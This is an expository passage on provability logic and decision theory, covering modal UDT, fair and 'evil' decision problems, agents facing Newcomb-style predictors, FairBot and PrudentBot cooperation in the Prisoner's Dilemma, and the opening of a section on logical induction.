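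### A logic of "it is provable that"

Provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, adds one symbol to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The symbol is the box from Löb's theorem, and □S means "Peano arithmetic proves S". The sign ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the following axioms and rules:

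- Every formula that is true by its form alone, such as "S or not S", is an axiom.
- □(S → T) → (□S → □T). If the system proves a conditional and its first half, it proves the second half.
- □(□S → S) → □S. This is Löb's theorem, stated inside the system.
- From S and S → T, derive T.
- From S, derive □S. Whatever GL proves is also provably provable.

GL does not have □S → S as an axiom, even though everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. If it did, GL would prove every S, including ⊥, by Löb's theorem.

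Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. A program can decide whether GL proves any given formula, although no program can do the same for Peano arithmetic. An ordinary computer can therefore work out what an agent described in GL does, even if the agent itself seems to need a halting oracle.

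The fixed-point theorem, which de Jongh and Sambin proved independently in 1975, lets formulas refer to themselves. If the letter p occurs in a formula F(p) only inside boxes, then there is a formula H without p such that GL proves H ↔ F(H), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. Without the condition about boxes, a solution may not exist, as with p ↔ ¬p, or may not be unique, as with p ↔ p, which every formula solves. The theorem also covers several formulas defined in terms of each other, such as those describing an agent and its world.

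Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, begins with an agent that somebody offers chocolate. Let A mean that the agent answers "yes" and U that it gets the chocolate. The agent's rule is to say "yes" if it can prove that "yes" leads to chocolate, and otherwise "no":

A ↔ □(A → U)

In an ordinary offer, the agent gets the chocolate exactly when it says "yes", so U ↔ A. Then A → U is trivially provable, so the agent says "yes" and gets the chocolate. If instead only people who say "no" get any, then U ↔ ¬A. The rule becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A and has the solution A = □⊥. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so □⊥ is false, and the agent says "no" and again gets the chocolate.

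Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry on a mathematics wiki, finds such solutions by going through a series of ranks, which one can think of as imaginary versions of arithmetic. At rank n, □S is true if S is true at every rank below n. No rank is below 0, so every □S is true at rank 0, including □⊥. At rank 1, Peano arithmetic is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. GL proves a formula without sentence letters exactly when the formula is true at every rank. From some rank onwards, the truth value of such a formula stops changing, and that is its value in real arithmetic.

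If A ↔ □¬A, then A is true at rank 0 because □¬A is true there. At every higher rank, □¬A is false because A is true at rank 0, so A is false. A is therefore true only at rank 0, as □⊥ is. The method also shows why the fixed-point theorem requires A to occur only inside boxes on the right-hand side. The value of A at each rank then depends only on its values at lower ranks.

### Modal UDT

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to get such formulas from programs. In a slightly simplified version of its example, U() returns 10 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. A() returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", and 2 otherwise. Write A for "A() = 1" and U for "U() = 10". The code gives U ↔ A and A ↔ □(A → U), the same formulas as for the ordinary offer of chocolate, so A() returns 1.

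In the formula for U, A appears outside any box because the world program can run the agent. The agent can't run the world and has to prove things about it, so U appears inside a box in the formula for A.

Modal UDT is the downward search written in this way: the agent takes the first action that provably leads to the best outcome, or failing that to the second-best, and so on. Number the actions from 1 to m and the outcomes from 1 (the best) to n. Let Aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i and Uⱼ that outcome j occurs. Then Aᵢ is true if and only if, for some j,

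□(Aᵢ → Uⱼ), and ¬□(Aₖ → Uₗ) for every pair (l, k) that comes before (j, i) in the search

except that A₁ is also true if the search finds nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, let A mean that the agent takes one box. A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing if and only if A is true. The four amounts that the agent might hope for are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. Nobody can get the first, so "one-boxing yields $1,001,000" amounts to ¬A, and "two-boxing yields $1,001,000" amounts to A. The search therefore asks at most three questions:

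| Statement | Provable if | If so, the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | □¬A | one box |
| two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | □A | both boxes |
| one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | always | one box |

This gives A ↔ (□¬A or ¬□A), and the ranks give the solution:

| Rank | □¬A | □A | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | both boxes |
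| 2 and above | false | false | one box |

So modal UDT takes one box and gets the million. A is false at rank 1, so Peano arithmetic doesn't prove A. It does prove A with the extra axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This axiom excludes ranks 0 and 1.

Slepnev also applies the method to a whole policy, in a version of Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. To get home, a driver must go straight on at one intersection and turn off at the next. The two look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. At each, he sees the result of a coin toss. The agent chooses one action for heads and one for tails, and the outcomes are ranked by how many of the four possible pairs of tosses bring the driver home. If he does the same thing on heads and tails, he never gets home. If he goes straight on after heads and turns off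 after tails, he gets home when the tosses are heads and then tails, which happens one time in four. No policy does better. The search finds no proof that some policy works for four, three or two pairs, then finds a policy that works for one.

### Fair problems

Some worlds reward an agent for the program it runs and not for what it does, like Schwarz's example of somebody who offers bad options to followers of FDT. In GL, one can define the remaining problems exactly. A decision problem is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome, with a slot *a* for the agent's action. The problem is *provably extensional*, or fair, if GL proves that

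if a and b are the same action, then P(a) and P(b) are the same outcome

for any two agents a and b. Every problem in which the agent's action occurs only outside boxes is fair. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is one of these, because its formulas treat her forecast as if she had simply run the agent's program.

A problem can be unfair if the agent's action appears inside a box, the symbol for provability. For example, suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both take action 1, but Peano arithmetic can prove this only about the first agent. A world in which the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists can therefore treat them differently.

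On a fair problem, an agent that could see the slot could try each action in it and choose the best, as one of Slepnev's readers suggested for the Newcomb program. *On notation for modal UDT* warns against writing the theory as though modal UDT could do this. Modal UDT receives a finished world, in which its own code already fills the slot, and has to find out from that world what its actions lead to.

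### Why some version of modal UDT succeeds on each fair problem

For every fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic plus φ.

1. Let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes action i. By fairness, any other agent that takes action i also gets f(i). So the best outcome anyone can get is the best of f(1), …, f(m). Call it j*, and let i* be the first action on the list that leads to it.
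2. Let φ be the table of these results: "always taking action 1 leads to f(1)", and so on for each action. Every line of it is true. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, it is still sound after we add φ.
3. The enlarged system can apply the table to the agent. Suppose that the agent takes action i. It then does the same as an agent that always takes action i. GL proves that the problem is fair, so the system can conclude that both get the same outcome, which the table gives as f(i). The system therefore proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ with j = f(i), for every action i.
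4. In particular, it proves that i* leads to j*. The search stops at this pair unless it has already stopped at an earlier one.
5. Suppose that it stopped earlier, at outcome j and action i. Then the agent takes action i, and by soundness it really gets j. But no agent gets a better outcome than j*, and by fairness no action before i* leads to j*. So the search can't have stopped earlier, and the agent gets j*.

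Step 3 requires that GL *proves* the problem fair, because the agent's system has to use that fact, while steps 1 and 5 require only that the problem is fair. Soundness rules out spurious proofs in step 5, as it did for the downward search in general.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that shows what φ contributes. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. This is a fair problem, and the best outcome is 10. Like the agent in the original example, modal UDT finds no proof in plain Peano arithmetic that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. The table φ for this problem reduces to the fact that Peano arithmetic is consistent. With that fact as an axiom, the agent can immediately prove that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1 and gets 10.

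φ specifies what each action earns for some other, very simple agent, so one might object that it simply gives the agent the answer. But the agent must still transfer those results to itself. The theorem shows that an agent inside the world can do this without anyone specifying where its code is in the world, and that no spurious proof interferes. Still, a designer who already knows what each action earns has little need for the agent, so the theorem would be of limited interest if φ always had to contain so much information.

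### "Evil" problems

No single φ works for all fair problems. Take any decision theory T that one can write in GL, and consider this world:

```
U():
    if A() = the action that T takes in this world:  return 5
    else:                                            return 10
```

The description is well defined even though it refers to what T does in the world it describes. T refers to the world only inside boxes, so by the fixed-point theorem T takes a definite action in this world, which we can call B. Writers on UDT call this T's "evil" problem. It is fair in the defined sense, since B is the same whichever agent we put in the world, and the agent's own action appears only outside boxes. T takes B and gets 5, while an agent that always takes some other action gets 10.

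When the problem is set against modal UDT with plain Peano arithmetic and two actions, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Both actions provably yield 5, because the agent always matches its copy in the world. The agent looks for a proof that action 1 yields 10, then for a proof that action 2 does, and finds neither. It then proves that action 1 yields 5 and takes it, whereas an agent that always takes action 2 gets 10.

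Choosing at random doesn't help much. Suppose there are ten actions, and the world program returns 10 only for the action that T is least likely to choose. T then gets 10 with probability at most one tenth, while some other agent gets it every time.

It is debatable whether T makes a mistake in its evil problem. If T had returned the other action, the copy in the world would have returned it too, and T would still have got 5. T loses only when compared with different programs, which is the comparison that the definition of fairness and the theorem both use. The winner also needs information that T can't have in time, since a designer must work out what T does before choosing the other action, and this advantage is much like that of an agent with eleven years to think over one with ten.

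The theorem establishes that for every fair problem there is a system with which modal UDT succeeds. The evil problems show that no single system works for every fair problem. These results are compatible because the theorem allows a different system for each problem, just as every number has a larger one even though no number is larger than all the others.

Three versions of modal UDT receive the following payoffs, calculated rank by rank. In the first world, action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

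| World | Plain Peano arithmetic | With ¬□⊥ | With ¬□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Evil problem for the plain version | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Evil problem for the version with ¬□⊥ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Evil problem for the version with ¬□□⊥ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For each row, some version of modal UDT gets 10, though the last row requires a stronger axiom than any in the table. Every column contains a 5, and would still contain one if we added more columns and an evil problem for each.

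### How much the agent needs to know

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* follows up a reader's suggestion that the agent shouldn't need the whole table. It shows that, on a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT uses a sound system that can prove which action that rival takes and which outcome it gets.

The proof is a shorter version of the earlier one. Let the rival take action i and get outcome j. The system proves both this and that the problem is fair, so it also proves that modal UDT would get j if it took action i. The search therefore stops at this pair or an earlier one, and earlier pairs never have a worse outcome. By soundness, the agent gets the outcome of the pair where the search stops.

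In the evil problem for the plain version, the rival that always takes action 2 gets 10 because the plain version takes action 1. Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that the plain version takes action 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to the plain version. Peano arithmetic with ¬□□⊥ added can prove it, and modal UDT then does as well as the rival.

The discussion of *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a further simplification by Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, which removes the need for a special axiom for each problem. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, excludes every rank below n. A formula without letters keeps the same value from some rank onwards, so a large enough n excludes all the ranks where its value differs from the true one. The system can then prove or refute the formula. The results of the constant agents are formulas of this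 kind, so for every fair problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome if its system includes a strong enough consistency axiom. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

This answers most of the objection that φ gives the agent the answer. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ contains nothing about boxes, predictors or payoffs, and an axiom with a larger n implies all those with a smaller one. A designer can choose n knowing only how deeply the formulas nest □. If she has a finite list of fair problems, she can take the largest n that any of them requires. One agent will then do as well as possible on the whole list, so the list can't include the evil problem for that agent.

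### When the payoff depends on a proof about the agent

The theorem gives no guarantee when the agent's action appears inside a box. Suppose that action 2 always yields 5, and that action 1 yields 10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take it:

```
U():
    if A() = 2:                                    return 5
    if Peano arithmetic proves "A() is not 1":     return 0
    else:                                          return 10
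```

An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10, because a sound system can't prove that it does anything else. Modal UDT in plain Peano arithmetic does the following:

| Rank | Does Peano arithmetic exclude action 1? | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and above | no | 2 | 5 |

At rank 0 every sentence has a proof, so the proof search succeeds on the first sentence it tries and the agent takes action 1. But at this rank Peano arithmetic also "proves" that the agent won't take action 1, so the payoff is 0. The agent takes action 1 at no other rank, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2.

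Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1, so if we keep that fact fixed and imagine the agent taking action 1, it gets 10. The agent's proof is instead about a version of arithmetic in which the agent takes action 1 *because* the system has proved that it won't. The chicken rule, which the downward search follows implicitly, guarantees that every action is taken in some such version, but it doesn't guarantee that the result there is what the action would lead to.

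The agent gets no warning of this, because its system proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. It therefore never finds the conflicting statements that would reveal a spurious proof. By contrast, in a world that rewards action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it isn't, the plain version can't prove what either action leads to, and the missing proofs show that it may choose badly.

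A stronger system helps the agent only while the world program uses a weaker one. If we add ¬□⊥ to the agent's system and leave U() unchanged, the agent can prove that action 1 yields 10. If U() uses the agent's new system too, the agent goes back to action 2 and gets 5. The same happens with any true axiom that both use. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a related world in which an agent that moves to a stronger system each time a search fails also does worse than one that always takes the same action.

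In another world of this sort, no extra axiom helps even if U() never changes. There are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent gets the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it won't take action 1. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the good outcome. Modal UDT never does:

1. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, with or without extra axioms.
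2. Modal UDT's first question is whether action 1 leads to the best outcome. It would find a proof and take action 1.
3. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning. If it also proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, it would have proved that it is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem it can't do that, so it has no such proof, and the agent gets the bad outcome.

A designer could make the agent succeed by having it consider action 2 first, but it would then fail in the mirror-image world, where the agent gets the good outcome if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it *does* take action 1. No theory written in GL succeeds in both worlds. To do so, it would have to take action 1 at every rank in one world and action 2 at every rank in the other. But at rank 0 every box is true whatever it contains, so a theory that refers to the world only inside boxes takes the same action in both.

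Both worlds where modal UDT fails are unfair by the definition, since they can give different outcomes to two agents that take the same action. In the last example, an agent that takes action 2 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent does take action 2, but it gets the bad outcome because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent takes action 2.

Yet "unfair" seems a strange word for these worlds. Someone who fills a box only if she can prove that you will leave the other one behind is forecasting your choice with the means she has, not punishing you for how you think. She may have no way to run your program. The evil problem, however, counts as fair even though it is designed to make one particular theory lose. So provable extensionality is the right condition for the theorem, but it doesn't separate reasonable tests of an agent from unreasonable ones. In practice, it picks out the problems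 in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on what can be proved about it.

That leaves out most problems with more than one reasoning agent, since each may act on what it can prove about the others. In the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev called modal UDT "single player only" and said people should give up hope of deriving a theory of games from it. A reader proposed a test in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple fixed rules. Two agents with access to a provability oracle would try to fill the grid with different patterns. Slepnev expected each to be unpredictable to the other, so that neither could prove enough about its actions to choose one. He also thought our world looks more like such a grid than like a formula of GL, and that a theory for our world would have to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

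## When the predictor knows less than the agent

In the worlds where modal UDT fails, the payoff depends on what somebody can prove about the agent. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem with this feature, known as "agent simulates predictor". Slepnev published it a year later in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It knows only that the agent follows UDT and has enormous computing power, and it bases its prediction on those facts. The agent can run the predictor's entire program.

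Suppose the agent begins by computing the prediction. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better than taking one, whatever the prediction is. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so she expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to compute the prediction might have got $1,000,000.

Choosing a policy by the prior doesn't help, because the agent hasn't observed anything. It learned the prediction by calculation. UDT as described so far tells an agent to set aside its observations, but not the theorems it has proved, when it chooses a policy.

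### Two searches of limited length

One of Slepnev's readers objected that the problem doesn't say what the predictor does if she finds no proof either way. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, she leaves the box empty. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the programs are:

```
U():
    if P() = 1:  box = 1,000,000    else:  box = 0
    if A() = 1:  return box         else:  return box + 1,000

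P():
    search proofs of length up to L for "A() = 1" or "A() = 2"
    if the first one found proves "A() = 1":  return 1
    else:                                     return 2

A():
    for u = 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        search proofs of length up to M for "if A() = a then U() = u"
        if the search finds one:  return a
    return 2
```

One program uses Peano arithmetic. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. Give ZFC to the agent and Peano arithmetic to the predictor, and let L be large enough for a proof that traces the agent's whole run step by step. The agent then takes one box:

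1. If A() = 1, Peano arithmetic can prove it by tracing the run. The predictor finds a proof and fills the box.
2. If the predictor finds a proof that A() = 1, then A() = 1, because Peano arithmetic is sound.
3. ZFC can prove both of these facts briefly, without tracing anything. So it proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000".
4. It has no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. The agent would act on such a proof and would have to receive that amount, which nobody can get when the prediction is correct.
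5. The agent therefore acts on the statement in step 3 and gets the million.

If M increases while both sets of axioms stay the same, the agent's search eventually includes a proof that traces the predictor's run. By then the predictor can no longer trace the agent, because the agent's search has become far longer than hers.

1. Suppose that she fills the box. The agent can prove this by tracing her search, so it proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. That is the best outcome on its list, so it takes both.
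2. But she fills the box only after proving that the agent takes one box. Peano arithmetic would have proved something false, so she doesn't fill it.
3. The agent traces her search, proves that the box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

The longer search has cost the agent $999,000. The post gives the first case, with no limit on the predictor's search, and another in which the two systems are swapped. In that case, the predictor has ZFC, so she can prove that the agent will take both boxes.

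| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, short | Peano arithmetic, long enough to trace the agent | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC, long enough to trace the predictor | Peano arithmetic, short | both boxes | $1,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, short | both boxes | $1,000 |

A commenter pointed out that an agent using Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes, since it has no grounds to trust the predictor's reasoning. He still found it worrying that the agent proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" but doesn't prove the corresponding statement for $1,000,000. In the middle row, the agent can prove that the predictor never makes a false forecast, yet it still loses the million, which suggests that distrust is not the main problem.

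### A game of naming numbers

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, in which the same weakness affects bargaining. A human and an agent that follows UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human has only heard that UDT is a very good predictor. He reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes and choose its best reply, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

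Once the human writes 9, the agent's best reply is 1, since 0 pays nothing and any number above 1 ruins the deal. But he wrote 9 because he expected that reply. If he had expected the agent to write 5 whatever he did, his best choice would have been 5. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They compare the human's ignorance to the advantage of moving first.

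### Deciding before the calculation

The table suggests that the agent should decide before it has simulated the predictor. An agent with a small M does this, and it gets the million if the predictor can trace its search. But it is hard to make M large enough for the agent to find the honest proof about one-boxing while keeping the whole search short enough for the predictor to follow. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, an agent that considers proofs of up to 20 symbols has about two million strings to search, so a predictor who relied on tracing would need proofs millions of symbols long. In practice she would need a shortcut, such as a general argument that agents of this design take one box.

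Another idea is to let the agent reason about its own use of proofs. It might prove that acting on any very long proof leads to $1,000, and so prefer a short one. Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent then ignores it, but the agents described so far cannot ignore a proof that some action earns more money. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the agent simulate one version of itself that takes both boxes and another that takes only one, see that the second does better, and copy it. This helps only if the predictor can foresee the copying and the agent keeps to its choice even if it later computes the prediction for its actual program.

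Nesov proposed in 2012 that the agent should prevent itself from predicting the predictor's forecast. His predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and forecasts two-boxing if she fails. If her proof system is sound, a forecast of one-boxing is therefore true. The agent adapts the finite diagonal step, which normally stops it from proving its own action too early. If it proves within M steps that she forecasts one-boxing, it takes both boxes. That would make her forecast false, so the agent won't find such a proof within M steps. The agent only needs to prove that if it takes one box, she forecasts one-boxing, and it may still be able to do so.

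Dai objected that if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a trace of her run proves that she does, so a long enough search must find that proof. Nesov answered that the agent never searches that far, because it finds the conditional proof early and acts on it. M is very small compared with what the agent could do. His proposal is therefore another way of deciding early, with a rule that blocks any shortcut to the forecast before the agent decides. He hoped that deciding early would make the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand, but he left proving that both the agent and the predictor succeed as an open problem.

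Dai also objected that the agent must know which parts of the world are "opponents" whose decisions it should make unpredictable. He called this a potentially "show-stopping problem". Nesov replied that he had collected uses of a trick and had not proposed a complete algorithm. He added that perhaps the agent should make all sorts of facts unpredictable, provided it can still predict them given its own action.

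The agent can't do this for every fact, though. Suppose it applied the rule to the statement that 97 is prime, and resolved to do something foolish if it found a proof. A proof exists whatever the agent resolves, so the agent would find it and do the foolish thing. The threat in Nesov's rule is harmless only when the fact depends on the agent. To use the rule safely, the agent must already know a good deal about which facts depend on it, which is what proof search was supposed to discover.

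### Choosing a policy on a small budget

The agent can also separate the choice of a policy from the calculations that the policy uses. It first uses a small amount of computation to choose a map from the results of later calculations to actions. It then calculates for as long as it likes and takes the action that the map gives. In Drescher's problem, the map might be "take one box, whatever the simulation shows". The predictor has to follow only the short first stage, so the agent can then simulate her without harm. The agent can still use its full computing power where that helps, for example if it also has to factor a large number.

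This treats the result of a calculation as UDT treats an observation, so Drescher's problem becomes much like the transparent version of Newcomb's. It also has the same difficulty with priors. In the number game, suppose the agent adopts the policy "write 5, whatever number I calculate that he writes". Let q be the probability that the human anticipates this and writes 5 too; otherwise he writes 9. The policy earns $5q on average, and giving way to a 9 earns $1, so the policy is better when q exceeds 1/5. The agent has to estimate q during the first stage, before it simulates him. If it overestimates q, it will write 5 and get nothing, even after it has proved that he wrote 9.

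A designer must also choose the size of the budget. If it is too small, the agent chooses its policy from poor guesses, and if it is too large, the agent has already computed the prediction by the time it chooses. An agent that faces a slow predictor in one problem and a fast one in another may have no single budget that suits both. When a problem recurs many times, the agent might learn a suitable budget by trying several and comparing its earnings, provided the predictor examines it again in each round. An agent that meets the predictor only once cannot learn the budget this way.

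### Is the problem fair?

Drescher's problem is unfair by the definition of fairness used for modal UDT, because the predictor fills the box for an agent whose entire program is "return 1" but leaves it empty for an agent that reaches the same answer after a search too long for her to follow. A defender of UDT can therefore say that the problem tests how an agent computes its choice rather than what it chooses.

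But the predictor is only forecasting with the means she has, as in the worlds where modal UDT fails, and she makes no mistake in any row of the table. The agent loses because it is designed to use its powerful computer before deciding, not because it owns one. The unfairness explains why the theorem about modal UDT doesn't apply here, but it seems a poor reason for a designer to be content with $1,000, since a simpler program in the same position would have received the million.

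### Programs that cooperate by proof

Proofs about other programs can also help. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that can read the other's code. The payoffs are the same as before: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied this game in 2004, called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither side would gain by submitting a different program.

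Two programs that each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will cooperate if their code is identical, but a stray comment in one is enough to make both defect. Simulating the opponent avoids this fragility but leads to an infinite regress when the opponent simulates too. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

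When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* gives a simpler version of the puzzle, in which a program searches for a proof, up to some huge length, that it will return 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. By Löb's theorem, it returns 1, just as the earlier agent gave up its coffee for a disaster because it could prove that it would.

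Slepnev was also the first to show that two FairBots cooperate. The argument by Barasz and colleagues works even if the two programs have different code. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The code of the two programs gives □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each. Hence □(A and B) → (A and B).
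4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Replacing one of the two FairBots with a program that defects would therefore lower that side's payoff from 2 to 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The two FairBots may be written in different languages, and they can even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

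### Cooperation with limited searches

A real program can't search proofs of every length, but two FairBots that each check only proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate whenever k is large enough (Critch 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them either expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

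Here □ₖS means "S has a proof of at most k symbols", and p(k) means "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". FairBot's code implies □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. By Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, a system that proves this for all k also proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The proof follows the usual one but counts symbols:

1. For each k, construct a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.
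2. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can check it at a moderate cost in symbols, and then derive p(k). For large k, the whole derivation fits within k symbols.
3. So □ₖp(k) holds, and by FairBot's code p(k) does too. This establishes ψ(k), by one general argument that covers every large k.
4. To apply the general argument to a particular k, one has only to write that number down, which takes about log k symbols. The resulting proof of ψ(k) is shorter than g(k).
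5. By the definition of ψ(k), p(k) follows.

The theorem allows the limit on the proofs, f(k), to be much smaller than k, but f(k) has to grow faster than the work needed to check a proof of about log k symbols. Critch expects that work to be roughly proportional to the length of the proof in a well-designed system.

Neither FairBot could trace the other's search within its own limit, just as the predictor with Peano arithmetic couldn't trace the agent with a large M. But neither has to, because the short proof doesn't trace either search. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The result holds if each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and if its limit includes an allowance that grows quickly enough with the length of the other's code.

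Critch also presents the result as a challenge to causal decision theory. FairBot doesn't cooperate with programs that defect, so no program can get a payoff of 3 against it. Yet a causal theorist would say that either FairBot could gain by defecting, just as they would say of two copies of one program.

### Why comparing actions breaks the argument

FairBot asks a single question, and a positive answer always makes it cooperate. An agent that compares all its actions asks several, and it acts on a proof of cooperation only if it has found nothing better. Let modal UDT, which searches from the best outcome downwards, play against FairBot:

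1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates.
2. It can verify that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates, and hence that defecting yields 3.
3. Nothing yields more than 3, and a sound system can't make the agent cooperate by proving that cooperating yields 3. So the agent defects.
4. Peano arithmetic has then proved something false. If it is sound, it has no proof that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects.

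This is the argument about the predictor and the agent with a large M, with FairBot in the predictor's place. The agent's own action can be calculated rank by rank, as for the other worlds in provability logic. Here cooperating comes first on its list of actions:

| Rank | The agent | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects |
| 3 and above | cooperates | defects |

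From rank 4 onwards, the agent's search finds nothing, so it falls back on the first action in its list and gets 0. It would get 1 if the fallback were defection, and a program that always cooperates would get 2. Modal UDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself because it can prove that the copy's action equals its own, but it has no such proof about FairBot.

An agent could win the million in Drescher's problem by imitating FairBot. It would take one box if it could prove that the box is full, and the predictor would fill the box if she could prove that the agent takes one box. With large enough limits on both searches, the argument for two FairBots applies unchanged. Yet from a proof that the box is full, the agent could also prove that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. The rule works because the agent doesn't look for this second proof, and its designer has to know beforehand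 that it shouldn't.

FairBot has a corresponding weakness, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2 when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues repair this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for that second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic with an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it exploits the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this kind that doesn't check how its opponent treats third parties can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with the program that always cooperates. They found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind, so PrudentBot's rule remains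 one that people designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than one that an agent derived by comparing the consequences of its actions.

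## When the agent is uncertain about mathematics

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for a decision that depends on a mathematical question it lacks the time to settle. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the trillionth digit of π is not 7 and loses $1 if it is. The bet is worth about 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $1 = $8.90, but an agent that can check only short proofs finds no proof of either outcome, so it has no grounds for taking the bet. Most consequences of real actions are similarly hard to prove. Even an agent that knows its world program exactly can seldom trace the program to the end, so it needs probabilities for claims it has neither proved nor refuted. In Dai's 2009 formulation, the agent's mathematical intuition supplies these probabilities.

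### Prices for unproved sentences

The ordinary laws of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of its certainties, including every digit of π. The usual argument for these laws is that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent and also sees all the logical consequences of the agent's beliefs. But for an agent that has to calculate, there is no sharp line between what it knows and what it could work out.

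Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is less demanding. The agent's probabilities are each day's prices in a market, where every sentence of arithmetic has a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The traders are computer programs, and a separate process settles the contracts by proving theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price of "this digit of π is 7" stayed at ½ for one digit after another, a simple program could make unlimited profits by selling the contracts, so the price has to approach 1/10 for digits that are too hard to compute in time. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and prices on early days can be almost anything.

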